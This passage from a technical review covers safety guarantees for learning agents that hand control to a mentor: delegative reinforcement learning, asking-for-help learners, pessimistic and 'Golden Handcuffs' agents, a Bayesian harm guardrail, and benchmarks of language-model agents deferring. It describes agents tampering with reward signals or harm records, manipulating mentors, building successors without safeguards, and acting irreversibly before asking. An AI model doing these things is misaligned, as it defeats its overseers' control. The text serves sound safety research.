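The learner divides time into blocks of T steps. At the start of each block, it draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for the world that hypothesis describes. Before each action, it checks whether at least one surviving hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action. If so, it delegates to the mentor.

After each step, the learner updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule, using the new state and any action the mentor took. It permanently discards every hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the block it takes actions that the mentor might take under every surviving hypothesis, and delegates when no such action exists.

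In the earlier example of two worlds, either action a or action b is fatal and the other earns 1 per step. We now add a harmless action c that earns 0.5. The mentor knows which world it is in, but takes the good action only 2% of the time and c otherwise. Suppose b is fatal and the learner's next choice would be a. Under the other hypothesis, where a is fatal, the mentor would never take a, so the learner delegates. The mentor usually takes c, and the learner learns nothing because c is equally likely in both worlds. After 50 delegations on average, the mentor takes a. The wrong hypothesis then has probability zero, and the learner takes a from then on.

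The mentor alone would earn 0.51 per step, while the learner eventually earns 1. A learner that always delegated would also avoid the trap, but its regret would be 0.49 no matter how long the horizon was. Without a mentor, a learner's regret would be at least 0.5 in one of the two worlds. The theorem therefore shows that a learner can avoid traps it doesn't know about in advance and eventually outperform its mentor.

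### Why the learner stays out of traps

The learner can't enter a trap as long as it hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis. It acts without delegating only when the mentor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis, including the true one, and the real mentor never takes a fatal action.

The learner risks discarding the true hypothesis. Each time it discards anything, the chance that the true hypothesis has fallen below the threshold is at most η. It can discard hypotheses at most N − 1 times, so the overall chance of losing the true one is at most (N − 1)η, averaged over the hypotheses. The learner has to accept some risk of this kind, because otherwise one far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate repeatedly.

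Delegation becomes rare because it is informative. In the typical case, the mentor has a chance above ε of taking the proposed action under one hypothesis and no chance under another, and both hypotheses have probability at least η, so the mentor's choice helps the learner tell them apart. Kosoy shows that each delegation reduces the learner's uncertainty by an expected amount of order ηε. This uncertainty starts at ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε).

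### The bound in numbers

With suitable values of η and T, the regret under every hypothesis is below

C × (N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1))^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here A is the number of actions, and C is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. The term t is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a non-fatal mistake can lose, averaged over the hypotheses. Regret goes to zero as the horizon grows, but slowly, since halving the bound takes a horizon 16 times as long.

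With 10 hypotheses, 10 actions, ε = 0.01, t = 9 and C = 1, the product in the first bracket is 10⁶ × 2.30 × 110 × 10, or about 2.5 × 10⁹. To bring the regret below 0.1, this product times (1 − γ) has to be below 0.1⁴, so the horizon has to be about 2.5 × 10¹³ steps, or 800,000 years at one step per second. With 1,000 hypotheses, the horizon has to be about 8 × 10²⁵ steps.

A regret of 0.1 is also a weak safety guarantee, since it is compatible with a 10% chance of losing everything at once. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 2.5 × 10³³ steps, even with only ten hypotheses.

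For the horizon of 2.5 × 10¹³ steps, Kosoy's formulas give η = 0.001 and T = 1,000. The chance that the learner discards the true hypothesis is then at most 0.9% on average over the ten hypotheses, but it could be as high as 9% under one of them. If the learner keeps the true hypothesis, it delegates at most about 620,000 times on average, or once in 40 million steps.

The guarantee that covers every hypothesis separately is weaker and allows up to a 20% chance of more than 45 million delegations. A mentor making one decision a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 360 years to handle that many.

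These are all upper bounds, and they may be very loose. In the example with two worlds, the learner needed about 50 delegations. Much of the factor N⁶ comes from one crude step in the proof, which bounds the average regret over the hypotheses and then bounds each single regret by N times that average. Bounding only the average would require a horizon of 2.5 billion steps, but an average of 0.1 over ten hypotheses allows total loss under one of them. Kosoy doesn't prove that any learner needs such long horizons, and expects that other bounds are possible, for instance in terms of the number of states and actions.

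### The assumptions for a deployed model

The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, so a large state space isn't an obstacle in itself. The number of hypotheses, N, is a much bigger problem. If each setting of a billion 64-bit parameters counted as one hypothesis, N⁶ would have more than 100 billion digits. The bound for exponential weights depends only on ln N, but a learner can satisfy it and still fall into traps. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees* (2025) instead assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states.

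Realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the list, matters even more here than in most regret bounds because the safety argument depends on it. Suppose an office assistant has ten hypotheses about which files its mentor would send to a supplier. The mentor would never send one confidential file, but might send it under all ten hypotheses. The assistant then sends the file without asking. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes argues that realizability is impossible in a complex real environment, partly because a true model of the world would have to include the computer that runs the AI. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens the assumption by letting a hypothesis leave part of the world's behaviour unspecified.

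The learner also needs the exact probability of every hypothesis and the best policy for each, and a neural network contains no such list. The learner delegates only if the mentor's probability of taking an action is exactly zero under some hypothesis. A language model trained to predict the mentor's actions would normally give every possible output a probability above zero, so a learner using its predictions would never delegate. A developer could replace zero with a small cutoff, but the theorem wouldn't cover the modified learner.

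In her replies to Byrnes, Kosoy says that she makes no strong claims about how future AI algorithms will work. She treats a Bayesian regret bound as a useful property to want in an algorithm, whether or not the algorithm reasons in a Bayesian way. On this view, the delegative algorithm is mainly a proof that some learner can have the property. This is a reasonable use of the theorem, but somebody still has to prove a similar bound for the systems that developers deploy. Byrnes doubts that proving such a bound can work as an indirect way to rule out dangerous behaviour.

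The learner and the mentor must also have the same actions available. Byrnes explains that this requirement fits a person and an AI that can press the same keys on a computer better than a person and a robot sharing a kitchen. Software agents come fairly close to meeting it. Many of them ask a person to approve risky commands, but this differs somewhat from delegation because the mentor in the theorem chooses an action without seeing what the learner would have done. Somebody who approves a command out of habit reveals little about what they would have typed.

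No human mentor is safe in every state. If the mentor makes a fatal mistake in one of every million decisions, the chance of at least one fatal mistake in 620,000 delegations is 46%. These mistakes also weaken the learner's safety check, because the learner treats an action the mentor takes once in a million decisions as just as safe as one the mentor takes every day.

The requirement also covers states the learner has brought about. An engineer who is careful with their own code may still do damage when an agent hands them a half-finished change to a system they have never seen. Notes from the agent could help if they are accurate and the engineer has time to read them.

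### Corrupted states

The theorem assumes that the learner always sees the true reward, but a capable agent might tamper with the reward signal or manipulate the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), an earlier and more general treatment, deals with these *corrupted* states, in which neither the reward nor the mentor is still reliable.

The guarantee assumes that no action the mentor might take in an uncorrupted state can lead to a corrupted one. It also assumes that some nearly optimal action is certain to avoid corruption, and that any two hypotheses assign the same reward to a state that both treat as uncorrupted. The proof replaces all corrupted states with a single dead state with a reward of 0 and no way out. This makes corruption an ordinary trap, and the regret shrinks at the same rate as before. The learner avoids tampering with its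 reward signal, however high the resulting signal would be, because the mentor would never do so.

The same post extends the result to an infinite set of hypotheses, provided they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Regret still goes to zero under each hypothesis, but Kosoy does not give a single rate that holds for all of them.

In an even earlier version, only the mentor could see the reward, and the learner had to infer it from the mentor's behaviour. Total regret over a horizon of n steps grew more slowly, as n^(2/3) instead of n^(3/4). But the mentor's most likely action had to be optimal at every step, which left the learner much less room to improve on the mentor.

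Kosoy calls the requirement that the mentor never cause corruption or catastrophe "still unrealistic for humans in the real world." The requirement also rules out the use that interests her most, an AI that prevents catastrophes. If a disaster could strike at any moment, every delay loses some long-term value, so the mentor would already have to be handling the danger optimally.

### Catastrophes that the mentor cannot prevent

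Kosoy's follow-up, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, therefore divides the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. In dangerous states, a catastrophe can happen at any step with a small probability δ, and the mentor may also make harmful choices at about that rate. Once the danger has passed, the mentor must again avoid all traps.

In the post's example, someone has to find the one plan that removes the danger. A plan consists of n yes-or-no choices, and carrying out a wrong plan is fatal. The mentor adds and deletes choices at random. When a plan is complete, the mentor approves it with probability ε if it is right and δ = 1/n⁵ if it is wrong.

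For n = 100, the catastrophe comes after 10 billion steps on average. There are about 10³⁰ possible plans, so a mentor searching at random will almost certainly be too late. The learner, however, has a short list of hypotheses about which plan is right. It can write out a candidate in 100 steps, delegate the decision to approve it, and learn from the mentor's response. Its chance of a catastrophe is at most a constant times 1/n^(1/4). If the constant is 1, this bound is about 0.3 for n = 100 and 0.1 for n = 10,000.

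The mentor in this example can recognize a good plan but can't find one, which is often true of people too. The error rates are much less realistic. For n = 100, the mentor can approve a wrong plan at most once in ten billion times, even though a more capable agent may have produced the plans it judges. The learner's advantage also depends on having the right plan on its list of hypotheses, because the theorem doesn't apply otherwise.

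## Learners that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

To decide when to ask for help, the delegative learner needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. A learner can instead ask whenever its situation is too far from any it already knows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that such a learner can be almost as safe as its mentor while asking in a shrinking share of steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from safety to reward.

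### The chance of avoiding catastrophe

In the 2024 model, a catastrophe is any irreparable error. At each of T steps, the learner sees a state and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do in that state. Each action has a *payoff* between 0 and 1, the chance that it causes no catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The product of all T payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's, both computed on the states the learner meets.

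The learner learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Sublinear regret is too weak a goal here. Suppose a learner adds a risk of 1/√T at each of T steps. Its average extra risk goes to zero as T grows. But when T is a million, the extra risk is 0.1% per step, and the chance of surviving every step is at most 0.999^1,000,000, or less than 10^−434. To keep the total extra risk at 1%, the average would have to be about one in a hundred million per step. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to go to zero as T grows. This is possible because a learner that knows it faces a longer run can be more cautious from the start, even though the accumulated risk can't fall during a run.

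### Why a mentor is not enough

The 2024 paper proves that having a mentor isn't enough to achieve this goal. For any learner whose number of questions grows more slowly than T, there are environments where the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

In the proof, the state is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into many equal sections. In each section one action is safe, while the risk of the other rises from zero at the edges to a small peak in the middle. A separate coin flip for each section decides which action is safe, so the learner can't use an answer in one section to work out the safe action in another.

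With 10,000 sections and a risk that rises with a slope of 1, the wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. If the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, it has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about 450,000 steps. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, even if it knows all the states in advance.

No learner can do well in this environment because the mentor's policy can switch between the two actions arbitrarily often. The positive theorems therefore assume that the learner knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, which is a form of realizability. The class must also have a finite VC or Littlestone dimension d. Both are standard measures of how many arbitrary patterns of choices a class can reproduce. If only the VC dimension is finite, the states must also be somewhat random. For example, the class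 of policies that take a given action below a single cutoff and the other action above it has a VC dimension of 1.

### Local generalization

The learner must also be able to transfer what it learns between similar states. Plaut and colleagues describe each state by n numbers, so that it is a point in n-dimensional space, and assume *local generalization*: for any two states s and s′,

|payoff in s of the mentor's action for s − payoff in s of the mentor's action for s′| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

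If L is 1, copying the action the mentor took in a state 0.01 away adds at most one percentage point to the risk. The risk may jump between neighboring states, as long as the copied action is not much worse than the one the mentor would take in the current state. Unlike SafeOpt, which needs its slope limit as an input, this learner can run without a value for L, which affects only the size of the bound. It only has to measure the distance from its current state to the nearest relevant state in its memory.

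The 2025 paper gives the example of spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters on an X-ray, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimeters, the assumption could fail for a description that records only the size. The paper's answer is that a better description would place these two cases far apart. That is fair, but it makes the assumption hard to check, because somebody who doesn't know where the risk jumps can't tell whether a description is good enough. The same problem arises with two shell commands that differ by one character. The 2024 paper also proves that no learner can achieve the goal without some assumption of this kind, even if the class of policies is simple.

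### The algorithm

At each step, a standard learner such as exponential weights proposes an action. The algorithm then finds the nearest state in its memory in which the mentor took that action. If this state is farther away than a threshold ε, the algorithm asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and adds the answer to its memory. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks the mentor at random in a small share of steps and uses those answers to train the standard learner.

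Suppose the state is one number between 0 and 1 and the run has a million steps. The 2025 paper's formulas give a distance threshold of 0.001 and about 31,600 random questions. A learner that proposes braking at 0.4207 may brake without asking if the mentor braked at 0.4200. If the mentor has only accelerated near 0.4207, the learner asks.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, which are steps where the learner's action differs from the mentor's. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the learner makes about 32 mistakes in this example. The threshold ensures that each mistake adds at most 0.001 × L to the risk, because the mentor took the same action in a situation within a distance of 0.001. The total extra risk is therefore about 3% if L is 1.

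### Three reductions

The proof in the 2025 paper starts with a learner for an easy problem, in which the learner observes the mentor's action after every step. It then converts this learner three times, each time into one for a harder problem.

The first conversion gives the learner feedback only when it asks. The learner asks at random steps, k times on average, and ignores all other steps, so each mistake it observes corresponds to about T/k mistakes in the whole run. The usual √T regret bounds would be too weak once multiplied by T/k. The argument works because realizability limits the observed mistakes to roughly d × ln k.

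Adding the distance check is the second conversion. It turns a learner that makes few mistakes into one that avoids catastrophe.

The last conversion requires no change to the algorithm. Since the learner never sees payoffs, its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The payoff can therefore be something unrelated to disasters, such as the chance that the next state falls within a particular set. The guarantee then implies that the learner ends up in good states about as often as the mentor would. The reward it loses is provably at most T + 1 times the bound on total extra risk.

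As in Kosoy's theorem, regret is measured against a reference policy that acts from the first step, so it includes everything the learner loses in a trap. In the example with one number, the bound is about 31,600 over a million steps, which allows a 3% chance of losing everything at the start. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states. Unlike the delegative learner, this learner is only guaranteed to approach its mentor's performance.

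### The number of questions

For states with n dimensions, the number of questions is at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The share of steps in which the learner asks is therefore about T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table drops all constants.

| Dimensions n | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Factor by which the run must grow to cut this share tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^4 |
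| 10 | 53% | 10^22 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^202 |

The 2024 paper has a weaker bound on questions, which gives 10% for one dimension.

The bound on total extra risk shrinks at the same rate. With ten dimensions and L = 1, the learner asks in about half of all steps, and the theorem still allows an extra risk of about 53%. The dropped factors make both bounds worse. The risk bound includes a factor of d × log T, which is about 14 for d = 1 and a million steps, so even the 3% for one dimension becomes 44%. The bound on questions grows with the nth power of the distance spanned by the states. In ten dimensions, doubling that distance multiplies this part of the bound by about a thousand.

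For a language model's internal representations with, say, 4,000 dimensions, the formula implies that the agent asks for help in 99.7% of a trillion steps. The situations an agent actually meets may fill only a small, lower-dimensional part of that space, which would greatly reduce the number of questions, but nobody has shown this for a deployed agent.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that its bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They expect that starting with a set of recorded mentor decisions could improve the bounds significantly, because the learner would not have to ask questions across the whole space. They also list as a limitation that the learner must know the class of policies and see the full state. Measuring distances perfectly amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which they call a major open problem.

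### Detecting unfamiliar situations

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut hopes that such theorems can serve as "conceptual signposts" for practical work. That work would then test the idea that a system should mostly follow an ordinary policy and ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar.

CoinRun, a simple video game, shows how hard the second part can be. During training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, and the agent learns to reach it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that asking for help consistently improved performance. But the agent's internal state did not seem to represent the coin, and detectors that read that state triggered requests for help only after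 the agent had made mistakes.

This is a failure of local generalization. Such a detector would assign a distance of zero to two screens that differ only in the position of the coin, although the mentor would act differently on them, so the condition would fail for every value of L.

In later CoinRun tests that Plaut describes, the mentor took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Several established detectors did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods asked when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. The other decided at random at each step whether to ask, which works because an agent still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. Plaut points out that this second method works only because pursuing the wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun. It therefore doesn't help against traps.

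*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) tested 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, in 19 simulated environments that differed from the training tasks. No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy.

### Language-model agents that defer or abstain

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest language-model counterpart to the algorithm. A small model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over for that step if the small model gave its own proposal too low a probability. On 400 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the small model Qwen3-80B succeeded 68% of the time alone and 81% with help from GPT-5.2 in about 15% of steps. GPT-5.2 alone succeeded 78% of the time. Calling GPT-5.2 at random steps instead gave 77%, so about nine percentage points of the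 improvement came from using the larger model at all, and about four came from choosing when to use it.

ReDAct has the same form as the theorem's algorithm but lacks its guarantee. It asks for help when the model's confidence is low, whereas the theorem's algorithm asks when the current state is too far from any state where a mentor took the same action. In a check on 2,411 steps, confidence was lower for a wrong step than for a right one only 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the household tasks, ReDAct also asked mostly late, after the small model had run into trouble. Its threshold was set to fit a budget of five calls per task, whereas the theorem's threshold shrinks as the run gets longer. Neither model learns from the answers, so the need for help never declines.

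Agents that must decide when to ask a person for help often don't ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or made unclear three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks and let agents ask for them. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 67% to 91% of the tasks when given all the facts, but only 1% to 39% when they had to ask. On database tasks, the best of the four, Claude Opus 4.6, obtained 61% of the missing facts, and little more than half of its questions were relevant. Training a smaller model to ask better questions improved its results, including on the kind of task it hadn't trained on.

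In these tasks, asking for help only in unfamiliar situations, as the theorem suggests, can also miss cases where the learner needs help. A request can closely resemble a thousand earlier ones and still lack a fact that only the user knows, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations might not flag it.

Sometimes the agent notices the problem too late. In one task from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seven of the 17 models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. The paper used 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs; random choices would get at most 25%. Models held back no more reliably when the task involved changing something than when it only asked for information.

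Explicit instructions can help models act more safely. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told 12 models to quit a task if they could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. On 144 risky simulated tasks, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and more than doubled its safety score, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe. Plaut, a co-author, notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of quitting from that of a general reminder to be careful. Another language model assigned all the scores.

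A model's answers about when it would stop to ask poorly predict how often it does so when acting. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) showed ten newer models a proposed action and asked whether to go ahead, then had them carry out the same tasks with simulated tools. When judging, all ten were less willing to go ahead with irreversible actions, by 17 to 63 percentage points. But every model stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A developer who tested only the models' judgments would therefore overestimate how often they ask.

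In separate tests where written policies determined the correct decision, three of these models followed the policies with at least 97% accuracy. For dangers that a developer can list in advance, a written rule is therefore more reliable than the model's own judgment about when to ask for help. The theorem was meant for dangers that nobody has listed, and for those an agent still needs a reliable signal that a situation is unfamiliar.

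## Bayesian agents that give up control when unsure

A Bayesian agent can get such a signal from its own hypotheses. When an action would lead to something new, hypotheses that have made the same predictions about the entire past can differ about what happens next. If some of them predict disaster, the agent can leave the decision to a mentor. This requires a vast set of hypotheses, but no measure of the distance between situations.

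### Why an agent should not try everything

An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. This is a much weaker goal than low regret against an optimal policy followed from the start. Even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it, because no policy could do better from there.

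Asymptotic optimality is still a dangerous goal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, with probability 1, an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" means that from some point on, the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to take even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. A chess program normally has no such opportunity, but an agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that state.

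Suppose the agent tries some plan 50 times in a situation that keeps recurring, and then never again. Some computable environment matches the real one until the 51st try, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent would never discover this, so it would stay below the optimum in that environment, which contradicts the assumption. It therefore has to keep trying every computable plan forever. If one of these plans has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 tries is 0.7%.

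The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment earns nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also gives no time scale, so the agent might last a very long time.

An agent that maximizes its expected reward can avoid this fate, because it may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, and an untested one either gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onwards or never gives any. After a failed test at step 100, the agent assigns only about a 1% probability to the second action ever giving a reward. Testing it again then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent sticks with the familiar action. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, but such an agent can miss good strategies, so they let a mentor do the exploring.

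### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020) added a worst-case rule in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent keeps its most probable hypotheses about the world, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy whose worst-case expected reward across these hypotheses is highest. If every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over if it would do considerably better than the agent under a hypothesis that the agent samples at random. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help goes to zero.

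Now take any event E that has never happened. One of the agent's hypotheses matches the real world until E happens and pays nothing from then on. No observation can count against it before E happens, so its probability stays in fixed proportion to that of the true hypothesis. As long as it is among the top hypotheses, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. (Untestable hypotheses of this form also undermine KL regularization, but here they make the agent more careful.)

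The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world and c is the weight of the modified world relative to it. If the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe and E adds 100 bits, keeping this probability below 1% requires a β within about 10^−333 of 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would in effect make w much larger. But even with w = 1, β would have to be within 10^−32 of 1.

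### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar caution from a simpler change. Their agent maximizes ordinary expected reward, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number, even though the real environment only gives rewards between 0 and 1. After a long run of such rewards, the agent expects them to continue, so it can gain at most 1 from a new scheme and might lose L.

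The agent's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate, and an n-bit program has prior weight 2^(−n). A policy's value is its average expected reward, with the same γ weights as in Kosoy's theorem, so it lies between −L and 1.

At each step, the agent calculates the highest value it can expect. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action. With L = 1,000,000, this *safety trigger* always fires once the agent assigns a probability of about two in a million to receiving −L forever.

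A random trigger lets the agent learn from its mentors. At step t, the agent hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. If γ = 0.99, then around step one million the agent has a 1% chance per step of handing over control for 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. By step 10^12, this share has fallen to about 4%. When neither trigger applies, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

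### The regret theorem

At every step, the regret theorem compares what the best mentor would achieve by taking over now with what the agent will achieve by carrying on. Over T steps, the sum of the agent's squared shortfalls grows no faster than T^(2/3) × ln T. The agent therefore does about as well as its best mentor, or better, in all but a share of steps that shrinks toward zero as T grows.

The constants are enormous, however. For a large L and a single mentor, the main term of the bound is

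4 × (L + 2)² × ln(1/w) × T^(2/3),

where w is again the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 10^30 and an environment of 1,000 bits, the bound is vacuous until about step 2 × 10^190.

Like the exponential-weights theorem, this one makes its comparison from the current position, so it doesn't protect against traps. The safety result has to provide that protection.

### The safety corollary

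Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history and decides whether E has just occurred. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has done so. C is a constant that depends on the programming language behind the prior, and Ebtekar and Cohen don't calculate it.

This holds because any program that simulates an environment can be extended with the K-bit program for E and an instruction to give a reward of −L forever once E occurs. The extension adds about K bits plus a constant. Until E occurs, the extended program makes exactly the same predictions as the original, so it keeps its share of the probability. When E occurs, programs of this form together hold a share of at least about 2^(−K), up to a constant factor. If L is as large as the corollary requires, this share brings the expected value down to −1 or below. The agent's own policy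 acts only if some action keeps the value above −1, and it takes the action with the highest value, so it never picks one that causes E.

This result has no failure probability, unlike the bound for the pessimistic agent. It also doesn't assume realizability (that the true environment is among the hypotheses), because the proof uses only the prior and the history so far. Only the results about performance need that assumption here, whereas the safety of Kosoy's delegative learner also depends on it.

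Once a mentor has caused E, the protection weakens gradually. The agent's own policy can cause E for the nth time only if

n × (log2(n + 1))² > L × 2^(−K − C).

If L is a thousand times the required minimum, the first 36 occurrences must all come from mentors.

### The price of a large L

A larger L protects against events with longer descriptions, but it also makes the agent hand over more often. Over the agent's entire life, the expected number of steps at which the safety trigger fires is at most

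L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w).

The table uses γ = 0.99, a true environment of 1,000 bits and C = 0, the most convenient value. The last column comes from applying the formula for repeated events to a trivial event, the start of another step, and assuming that a program to recognize it takes 10 bits.

| Description of the event (K) | Smallest sufficient L | Upper bound on safety handovers | Initial steps that mentors must handle |
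|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^6 | 7 × 10^10 | 37 |
| 50 bits | 10^15 | 8 × 10^19 | 10^9 |
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 9 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^23 |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of plain text, and a program that recognizes a real catastrophe would surely be much longer. Yet even for a hundred bits, the bound allows about 10^35 handovers. The bound might be very loose, but the last column shows that the agent does hand over control for a very long time. The world might turn bad at step 1,000 or at step 1,001, and each of these hypotheses has a short description. With L = 10^30, the agent can't dismiss any of them, so mentors choose every action for the first 2 × 10^23 steps, and the agent is as safe as its mentors but no more capable. At one step per second, this lasts about six million billion years.

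Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad. The safeguard can block an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has, just as it blocks a catastrophe. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that these are safe, and call for experiments to find out whether any L gives a useful balance.

They name other limits too. No computer can run the agent exactly, and a computable version that protects only against events that are quick to recognize would still be very slow. Mentors also inherit situations that the agent has created, so they may cause harm that they would never have caused on their own. The agent might also build a successor without the safeguard, and a mentor who takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. The corollary rules out building such a successor only if a short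 enough program can recognize one and no mentor has built one before.

### A guardrail based on the worst plausible hypothesis

A separate system can also provide the caution. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that checks every action an agent proposes and blocks those too likely to cause harm. The true probability of harm is unknown because nobody knows which hypothesis about the world is correct. The guardrail therefore looks for a hypothesis that is still plausible and predicts a high probability of harm.

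Suppose an agent is about to run a command that deletes a database, and the guardrail starts with three equally likely hypotheses. After the guardrail sees some evidence, the hypotheses have the following probabilities and predictions.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | 90% | 0.1% |
| Live database with a backup | 9% | 2% |
| Live database without a backup | 1% | 60% |

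The average chance of harm is 0.87%. A guardrail that used this average and blocked actions above 1% would let the command through.

For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues multiply each hypothesis's probability by the chance of harm it predicts. Their estimate is the chance of harm predicted by the hypothesis with the largest product. In this example, the hypothesis that the database is live and has no backup has the largest product, so the estimate is 60% and the guardrail blocks the command. They prove that, after enough data, the estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm, because the true hypothesis is then the most probable and another can have a larger product only by predicting more harm. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a developer can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

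An agent's observations usually depend on each other, since its actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound for this case that holds from the first step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior probability. The proof uses the fact that, given the observations so far, 1 divided by this posterior is not expected to increase at the next step. The chance that such a quantity ever rises by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

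The guardrail keeps every hypothesis whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all more probable ones. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true hypothesis at every step. The highest prediction of harm in the set is then an upper bound on the harm for every action the agent might propose.

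In the database example, the truth has a prior weight of 1/3. For 95% confidence, α has to be just below 0.0167, which excludes the hypothesis that the database is live and has no backup, and the bound is 2%. For 99% confidence, α has to be just below 0.0033, which includes that hypothesis and raises the bound to 60%. If the truth had a prior weight of 2^(−1000), 99% confidence would require an α below 10^−303, and almost any far-fetched hypothesis could then block an action.

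Harm can also go unrecorded, for instance because an agent tampers with the records. The hypotheses "this causes harm" and "this leads to a record of harm" make the same predictions until the recording first fails, so data can't distinguish them before then. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both. If the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to tamper.

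### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated row of ten slot machines. Each machine has ten visible on-or-off features. Its average payout is the number of its "on" features that appear in a hidden list, and individual payouts vary randomly around that average. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, and the agent learns about them from its payouts. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent's pursuit of high payouts therefore conflicts with its safety, as a company's pursuit of profit might. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail, each lasting at most 25 steps.

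For comparison, one guardrail used the average over all hypotheses and another used the true list, which a guardrail wouldn't normally have. With a strict limit on the chance of an explosion per action, both led to almost no deaths. With a limit of 10%, even the guardrail with the true list led to many, as expected, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

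The worst-hypothesis guardrail for dependent data rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so there were few deaths and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

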